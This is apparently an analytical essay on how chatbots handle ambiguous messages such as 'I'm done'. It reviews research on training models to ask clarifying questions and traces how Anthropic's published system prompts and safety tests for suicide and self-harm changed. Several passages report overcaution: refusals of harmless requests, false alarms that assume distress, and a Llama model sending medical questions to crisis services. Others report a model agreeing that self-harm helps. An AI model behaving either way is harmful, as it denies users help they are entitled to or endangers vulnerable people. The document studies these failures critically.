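The model trained with the two-part reward found the most readings on all three datasets. On Ambrosia, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting found every valid answer for only 16% of the ambiguous questions, so a larger model and more reasoning are poor substitutes for training on this task.

The trained model did less well at avoiding spurious readings. On clear questions about a passage, only 41% of its answers were correct, no better than before training. It included the right answer 91% of the time, but usually with at least one that the question didn't call for. This is probably because the reward on ambiguous questions doesn't penalize extra answers, and the researchers repeated the ambiguous examples until they outnumbered the clear ones three to one. When they didn't repeat examples, 82% of the answers to clear questions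 were correct, but the model found every reading for just 15.5% of the ambiguous ones. Saparina and Lapata argue that when safety is at stake, giving too many readings is better than silently committing to one. That is reasonable for a question about a drug dose, but the extra readings would be tiresome in everyday chat.

Saparina and Lapata also had three annotators judge whether each interpretation fitted its answer, using 172 pairs drawn from 30 ambiguous questions in each of the two training datasets. The annotators judged that it did in 90.0% of cases for Abg-CoQA and 91.7% for Ambrosia. A pair could pass even if the answer was wrong, because a user who can see which interpretation an answer belongs to can quickly reject it. The annotators did not say whether they would have preferred a list, a question or a single answer, and the paper leaves users' preferences as an open question.

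Lists also beat clarifying questions in their comparison. The list found all the valid answers for 61% of the ambiguous questions in Abg-CoQA and 74% of those in Ambrosia. The best version that asked an open question and then answered every simulated reply did so for 55% and 63%. But nobody had trained the model to ask, the test left out clear questions, and some failures occurred because the simulated user missed plausible replies. The more useful finding is that working out the readings first made the questions much better. Without that step, the success rate on Abg-CoQA was only 37%.

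Some questions have too many readings to list. About 7% of the questions in AmbigQA, the collection that includes "Who played Annie?", have more than five readings, and one has 41. Saparina and Lapata suggest offering the most likely readings as options and letting the user type something else if none fits.

### Training on the next turn

Ordinary preference training tends to discourage clarifying questions, so Zhang, Knox and Choi judged these questions by the answers they led to. They used simulated users instead of human raters. Each factual question had several annotated answers, and each simulated user wanted a different one.

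The table shows results for Llama 2, the oldest of the three small models they trained, on 1,960 test questions. The scores, out of 100, measure overlap with the expected answers.

| Version | Clear questions | Ambiguous questions | All | Replies per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answers | 25.4 | 16.8 | 21.1 | 1 |
| Always asks first | 38.3 | 28.2 | 32.8 | 2 |
| Chooses whether to ask | 28.9 | 21.1 | 24.3 | 1.56 |

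Always asking scored highest by far, but it also raised the score by about 13 points on clear questions, which had no ambiguity to resolve. Zhang, Knox and Choi conclude that questions can help a model recover correct answers in general. However, the simulated user knew the expected answer. The researchers threw out replies that contained it, but the remaining replies may still have included hints. Real users asking a factual question can't give such hints, because they don't know the answer.

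The training did more to teach the model to ask useful questions than to teach it when to ask them. The version that could choose whether to ask chose poorly, matching the human labels of clear and ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices made at the same rate. It was better at recognising clear questions that it could already answer correctly, at 61.9% against 55.4%.

### Counting needless and missed questions

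A model that asks about everything never misses an ambiguity, so a fair test has to count needless questions as well as missed ambiguities. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) count both in *When and What to Ask*. They removed details from exam-style problems and kept a checklist of what was missing. For example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes and sudden chest pain became "A patient presents with chest pain. Based on the ECG, what is the diagnosis?"

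They trained Qwen2.5 7B, another small open model, with points for each turn. The model lost 2 points for answering before the last turn and 0.8 for asking a question that covered nothing on the checklist. It earned 0.8 for a question that covered some of the missing details and 1 for a question that covered them all. On the last turn, it earned 1 point for a correct answer, lost 1 for a wrong answer, and lost 2 if it was still asking.

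On 400 problems with missing details, accuracy rose from 33% to 62%. The model got every missing detail before answering in 68% of cases, up from 21%, and kept asking after it had everything it needed in only 3%. Results were less favorable on a second test, drawn from IN3, a collection of vague and clear tasks.

| Model | Asked about vague tasks | Answered clear tasks without asking |
| --- | --- | --- |
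| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.8% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.7% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B before training | 64.7% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B after training | 94.1% | 62.5% |

After training, the model rarely failed to ask a question when one was needed, but it began asking needless questions on more than a third of the clear tasks. This is probably because the training problems had details removed, and the model always lost points for answering one straight away. The test was apparently tiny, though, with only 17 vague tasks and 8 clear ones, since every percentage is a multiple of 1/17 for vague tasks and 1/8 for clear ones. "More than a third" would then be three tasks.

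*CLEAT* (October 2026) reports that its training method achieved a better balance on tasks from the same collection. The trained model asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions and correctly chose whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions. The second figure counts needless and missed questions together as errors, so a developer who cares more about one kind would want separate rates.

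Models also differ in whether they ask too much or too little. *LHAW* (2026) studied agents on long tasks with missing information and used an AI judge to assess the runs in which agents asked something. The judge found that GPT-5.2 asked for more clarification than it needed in 38% of these runs, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31%. An instruction to ask more would therefore help the Gemini models but make GPT-5.2 ask even more unnecessary questions.

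### Assumed emotion and invented backstory

No published study has tested whether these training methods reduce assumed emotion or invented backstory. Researchers built them for factual questions, database queries, exam problems and agents' tasks, where the valid answers or missing details can be listed in advance. Zhao and colleagues state that their analysis does not cover stylistic effects such as perceived empathy. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) used real people to compare a health chatbot that asks for context with an ordinary one, but excluded questions about mental health. Litvak and Liu found that the list of unknowns reduced made-up details about users, but the list was an instruction in the prompt, not a training method.

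Success is likely to be only partial. A model that asks what the interview is for should be less likely to invent an employer. But Zhao and colleagues' scheme bases points on which missing details a question covers and whether the final answer is correct, so an unsupported remark such as "I know how hard you've worked for this" would not affect the score.

The methods also leave out the brief neutral reply. Berant and colleagues let their model guess, list possible interpretations or ask, and the other methods offer fewer choices. When a user writes only "interview tomorrow" or "resigned", the best response may often be to say little and let them go on. A model can't learn to do that from a training scheme that rewards only answers and questions.

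A clarifying question can also contain the assumption it should prevent. A chatbot that asks "What are you most nervous about?" has already assumed that the user is nervous. To catch this, researchers would have to check the wording of the questions as well as count them.

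## What developers tell their models to do

Developers can change how a chatbot answers "interview tomorrow" through training and by other means. In a post on user wellbeing, Anthropic describes three methods it uses for conversations about suicide and self-harm. During training, it rewards the model for appropriate replies, a standard based partly on people's preferences and partly on Anthropic's own idea of Claude's character. It gives the model further guidance in the system prompt. On Claude's website, a classifier (a small separate model) scans conversations for signs of risk and can show a banner with helplines.

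Developers also publish general guidelines and offer settings for tone and memory, and users can add their own instructions. Outsiders can see some of these much more clearly than others.

| Where someone can act | What outsiders can see |
| --- | --- |
| Training | How the finished model behaves and what the developer reports about it, but not the examples or rewards |
| Published guidelines | The full text, but not how closely training follows it |
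| System prompt | For Claude's consumer apps, the core text and its earlier versions |
| Tone and memory settings | The options and any stored notes the product displays, but often not the instructions behind them |
| The user's own instructions | Everything, but only for that user |
| Classifier and banner | The banner when it appears, but not what set it off |

### Settings, memory and the unpublished part of the prompt

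Anthropic publishes the current and past prompts for its consumer apps, as Willison (2026) noted with approval, but not those for Claude Code or Claude Cowork, its tools for programming and office work. Even the published prompts are only part of what the model receives. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) examined a leaked copy of that prompt, which has rules about web search and what Claude may remember that are missing from the published version.

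Under the memory rules, Claude can store a user's rent, mortgage payments and savings goals, but their salary and savings balance count as sensitive financial details. A high rent is some evidence of a high income, so a model that remembers the rent can still guess at the salary without having stored it.

*Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt*, a second-hand account from Analytics Vidhya, says that Claude must avoid phrases such as "I can see…" and "based on your data" when it mentions what it remembers, so that it comes across as a colleague with a good memory. This probably makes conversations more pleasant, but a user who reads "since you're moving to New York" can't tell whether Claude remembered the move or made it up. "You mentioned in an earlier chat that you're moving" would sound a little stiffer but let the user check.

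Users can turn memory on or off, choose a writing style and write standing preferences about tone, according to the published prompt in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026). A preference such as "Don't comment on my mood unless I bring it up" is good evidence of what a user wants because the user wrote it. But most people will think to write it only after a chatbot has annoyed them by commenting on their mood. A model can also apply such a request too broadly, as ChatGPT did when it promised someone who disliked the phrase "you're not crazy" that it would never mention their mental state again.

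### The constitution and the Model Spec

Claude's constitution contains Anthropic's most general guidance, including its advice on when to ask clarifying questions. Its warning against overconfidence would rule out telling a user who typed "resigned" that they must have had months of trouble with their manager. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on tests of Fable 5.1, confirms that the later stages of training aim to make the model's behaviour match the constitution. The card doesn't specify how much of that training dealt with unclear messages.

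OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it calls a living guide to how its models should behave. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, a commentary critical of the company, quotes OpenAI's Jason Wolfe announcing new guidance on wellbeing, support for users' real-world connections, and how models interpret complex instructions. The update also extended the self-harm section to cover possible signs of delusions and mania, with examples of how a model should respond.

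The new guidance could help a model detect that a person is losing touch with reality even if the person doesn't say so. But a model that looks for signs of illness also needs guidance on how much evidence is enough. If the threshold is too low, calm users will get the kind of reply that OpenAI tried to reduce with GPT-5.3 Instant.

### Anthropic's prompts from April to November 2026

Anthropic's published prompts show how its instructions about unclear messages changed over several months. *System Prompts* (2026) contains the prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, and *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026) contains the one for Fable 5, the first public model in a tier above Opus. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains three versions of the Opus 5 prompt. The last two titles are translated, but the prompts are in English.

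| Instruction | Opus 4.7, 16 April | Fable 5, 9 June | Opus 5, 24 July | Fable 5.1, 1 September | Opus 5, 9 November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Address an ambiguous query before asking about it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ask no more than one question per reply | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Check that an attachment is really there | Images | Files | Files | Files | Files |
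| Make no claims about the user's mental state or motives | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Name no diagnosis the user has not disclosed | No | Yes | In part | Yes | In part |
| Supply no causal story about disordered eating | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| In ambiguous cases, try to ensure the person is happy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| In a suspected crisis, avoid safety assessment questions | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

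The April prompt gives the fullest guidance on when to ask for clarification. Anthropic told Opus 4.7 that if a request leaves out minor details, the person usually wants an attempt now and does not want "to be interviewed first". Claude should ask first only if it can't answer without the missing information, for example because the user forgot an attachment. Before asking, it should also try any tool that could settle the matter, such as a search or the user's calendar. This is a good rule for "cancel the Friday booking", since the calendar may show only one booking that day. The published prompts for the later models reduce this guidance to a sentence about addressing an ambiguous query before asking for clarification.

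None of these prompts tells Claude to say which reading it has chosen. If a user types "interview tomorrow", Claude could follow the instruction by giving tips for job candidates and ending with a question, without mentioning that it had assumed the user was a candidate. The instruction also probably doesn't explain why models rarely ask clarifying questions in studies, because researchers usually test models through the API, where Anthropic doesn't apply these prompts.

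The rule about mental states first appears in June. The reason Anthropic gives in the prompt is that Claude's understanding depends on what the user types, which Claude can't verify. Claude would break this rule, for example, by saying "I can hear how overwhelmed you are" to a user who asked about train times. The rule also tells Claude not to speculate about other people's motives "unless specifically asked". This large exception covers a user who asks why a date left without mentioning meeting again, and Yuan and colleagues found that models tend to settle on one interpretation in that kind of case.

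The rule on diagnosis covers casual remarks as well as formal ones. Claude may describe what a user is going through and suggest a doctor or therapist, but it shouldn't call the experience depression unless the user has used the word. Opus 5 has only a shorter rule that Claude cannot diagnose anyone.

When a user shows signs of disordered eating, Anthropic forbids Claude to attribute their eating to a relationship, a trauma or some other circumstance they didn't name. Anthropic calls this "speculation presented as insight". Claude can instead ask what connections the person sees. The rule covers only these users, though the same reasoning applies when someone says they left a job and Claude invents a quarrel with their manager.

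Fable 5.1's prompt comes closer to a general rule against making things up. Claude must not use a name the user hasn't given, even one it could work out from an email address, because supplying a name is a claim about who someone is. If Claude has no real basis for a fact, it should say it doesn't know. Anthropic may have added this second rule because it found that, without web search, the new model declined to answer factual questions less often than its predecessor, and so gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones.

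Opus 5's November prompt had none of these additions, five months after the first appeared. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. The November prompt lists Fable 5.2 among the current models, so the Fable 5.1 wording may no longer be the latest for that line.

The prompts also contain a placeholder for the current date and time. When Claude told someone in the morning to go to bed, it may therefore have had the time at which the chat started, though in a long chat that time would go out of date.

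### Testing the instructions on "I'm done"

A user who opens a new chat and types "I'm done" may have finished an essay, given up on a job or a marriage, or typed in the wrong window, or they may be thinking of suicide.

Several of Fable 5.1's instructions affect the reply. Claude shouldn't say "You sound exhausted", which makes a claim about the user's mental state, or "Depression can feel like this", which names a diagnosis. It should try to address an ambiguous query before asking about it, but there is no query here to address. It should also let users go when they are ready to end a conversation. After an hour's work on an essay, "I'm done" probably means the user is ready to leave, but it can hardly mean that at the start of a chat. In ambiguous cases, Claude should also try to ensure that the person is happy and "approaching things in a healthy way".

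This last instruction doesn't strictly contradict the ban on claims about mental states, since a chatbot can find out whether people are all right without telling them they aren't. "Done with what?" would satisfy both instructions. "Done with a piece of work, or with things in general?" does slightly more for a person in danger, because the chatbot acknowledges the worse meaning without making a claim about the user.

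In practice, though, the two instructions can conflict. The prompt doesn't define "ambiguous cases". The line appears among rules about self-harm and psychosis, so Anthropic presumably means cases where it's unclear whether the user is at risk. But a model could apply it to any vague message. If a user sent only the word "resigned", wanting a definition, the model would then check whether they were happy.

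Happiness is also a strange goal. Someone who has just left a bad marriage can be miserable without being in danger or needing a chatbot to cheer them up. It would be better to ask Claude to allow that a person may be struggling, without saying that they are. This would protect the same people and fit better with the rule about mental states.

By 30 October, Anthropic had added a line to Opus 5's prompt telling it to avoid "safety assessment questions" when it suspects a mental health crisis, and to express concern and offer resources instead. Yet in September, reviewers had found that Fable 5.1's underlying model was more likely than its predecessor to ask users directly about suicidal thoughts, and Anthropic counted this as an improvement. The two positions are compatible if the line is aimed at a clinical checklist and still allows one plain question, but the prompt doesn't make that distinction.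 If a user writes "I'm done", a model that can't ask may instead tell them how worried it is, which is closer to assuming an emotion.

No published test shows how Claude resolves these tensions. Because the prompts are public, an outsider could run one fairly cheaply. They would send "I'm done" through the API a few hundred times with the full published prompt, then repeat the test without the line about happiness, and again without the line about mental states. People who didn't know which version of the prompt produced each reply would count the replies that attributed a feeling to the user.

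### Whether the instructions change behaviour

An instruction in a system prompt is good evidence that the developer noticed a problem, but it does little to show that the problem has gone. One of Fable 5.1's instructions is to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Breunig calls it a "hot fix" for a habit that Anthropic either couldn't train out or noticed too late.

There is clearer evidence that the instruction about missing files failed. It was in Opus 5's prompt on launch day, 24 July, but in the following days Nicholls's message "see the below —" only sometimes got a correct reply. A person would treat missing text like a missing file, though a very literal reading of the instruction might not cover this message, which didn't mention a file.

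Anthropic reports that in an automated audit of its behaviour, Fable 5.1's underlying model was less likely than previous models to "hallucinate inputs", which means treating information as present when nobody supplied it. The line about files is the same in the prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so the improvement is probably due mostly to training.

The best evidence that a particular instruction worked is about diagnosis. Anthropic's June report (2026) covers Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. The company's own policy experts found that Mythos 5 was more likely than an earlier model to introduce a diagnosis the user hadn't disclosed, such as describing distress as depression. Anthropic updated the system prompt before release and says that the model then did this less often on Claude's website. The reviewers also saw the model interpret, without basis,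 why users had disordered eating habits, and Anthropic says that the updated prompt largely fixed that too.

Anthropic reported both results itself and gave no counts, but they suggest why the rules exist. Opus 5 may lack these rules because Anthropic did not see the same faults in that model.

Mythos 5 also sometimes agreed that self-harm works as a way of coping, and Anthropic found this harder to change with instructions. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic added a line saying that Claude does not tell people that self-harm helps, even if they say it does, but this only partly fixed the problem.

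The table gives the results that Anthropic published in September on the effect of the system prompt as a whole. To test long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic's experts write a description of a user, including the user's aims and tactics. One Claude model plays that user while another replies. A conversation passes only if the replies are appropriate throughout. A separate test counts how often a model refuses harmless requests on the same subjects.

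| Model | Long conversations passed, no system prompt | Long conversations passed, with system prompt | Harmless requests refused, no system prompt | Harmless requests refused, with system prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 | 60% | 94% | 0% | 0.45% |
| Opus 5 | 69% | 90% | 0.09% | 0.45% |
| Sonnet 5 | 63% | 90% | 0.15% | 0.45% |
| Fable 5 | 58% | 100% | 0% | 0.43% |

The system prompt raised the pass rate by between 21 and 42 percentage points. For Fable 5.1, the margins of error are 14 points without the prompt and 7 with it, so its increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. This is strong evidence that instructions can change how a model handles distress. But the prompt has more than a dozen paragraphs on wellbeing, and Anthropic didn't test them separately, so it's unclear whether the line about mental states or the line about happiness contributed to the increase.

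The margins also suggest that each Fable score is based on only about 50 conversations, so even a model with a perfect score could have a true failure rate of around 6%. In June, Anthropic had reported 96% for Fable 5 on an earlier version of the same test.

### People who only hint

A chatbot that takes every message literally could fail someone in danger. People who are thinking of suicide don't always say so, and some may type two words to see how the chatbot responds. Failing to notice them is far worse than bothering someone who is fine, which is an argument for assuming distress whenever it might be present.

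Models do miss hints. *The AI Suicide Files*, by pithycyborg, gives a second-hand account of a test in which the company Rosebud presented 22 models with users who had lost a job and mentioned tall bridges. According to this account, 86% of them, or about 19, missed the warning and just gave information about bridges. Claude Opus 4 had a similar weakness in the study by Aquilina and colleagues.

In its prompts, Anthropic tells Claude to withhold information about things like bridges, tall buildings or medications if the person asking has also mentioned distress or a difficult experience, and to respond to "the underlying emotional distress" instead. This will sometimes be wrong, since an engineer who has just lost a job may want to know about bridges for an application. But what the person mentioned and what they asked both suggest a risk of suicide, and the possible harm is a death, so it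 is reasonable for Claude to hold back the information and ask how the person is doing. It would still be a mistake to tell the engineer that they are in despair.

A short message usually offers less evidence than that. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 people open a chat with "I'm done" and 50 of them are in danger. A model correctly suspects danger in nine out of ten of those cases, and wrongly suspects it in one out of twenty of the others. It will then suspect danger for 45 people who are at risk and about 498 who are not:

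share of suspicions that are right = 45 ÷ (45 + 498) = 8%

If the chatbot tells all 543 people that they seem to be in crisis, it is wrong about 498 of them. If it instead asks whether they are done with a piece of work or with things in general, it makes no false claim, and those 498 people lose a few seconds. It could even ask all 10,000 people, which would give the other five in danger a chance to answer. The safety argument therefore supports asking, but an 8% chance of danger is far too low to justify telling people how they feel.

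### What the tests count as a false alarm

Anthropic reports that, with the system prompt, Fable 5.1 refused fewer than one in 200 harmless requests about suicide and self-harm. But the test counts only refusals. A reply would presumably pass if Claude fully answered a researcher's question about suicide prevention, then added that it could tell how much pain the researcher was in. Calm users complain about this kind of false alarm. Shi and colleagues described a more serious kind, in which a Llama model sometimes sent users to crisis services instead of answering their medical questions.

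Anthropic's most relevant test of unclear messages is in its post on wellbeing, which covers the Claude 4.5 models without a system prompt. The test used single messages that were clearly concerning, harmless, or ambiguous, with the ambiguous group including indirect expressions of distress. The models responded appropriately to between 98.6% and 99.3% of the clearly concerning messages and refused at most 0.075% of the harmless ones. Anthropic gives no separate figure for the ambiguous messages, which are the closest to a message like "I'm done".

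Anthropic's tests of longer conversations check whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers resources "without being overbearing". Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of those scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 in 78% and the older Opus 4.1 in 56%. Each figure combines missed distress with excessive concern, so a model could improve on one while getting worse on the other. Separate rates would be much more useful, as they are for needless and missed clarifying questions.

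Anthropic deliberately accepts some false alarms but limits their effect. When someone asks a purely factual question about suicide, Claude should answer, note at the end that the subject is sensitive, and offer to help find support if the person is struggling themselves. A nurse looking up statistics will get an offer they don't need, but its wording doesn't assume that they are struggling. Similarly, the banner on Claude's website can appear for fiction about suicide as well as for real danger, so some novelists will see a list of helplines while drafting a chapter.
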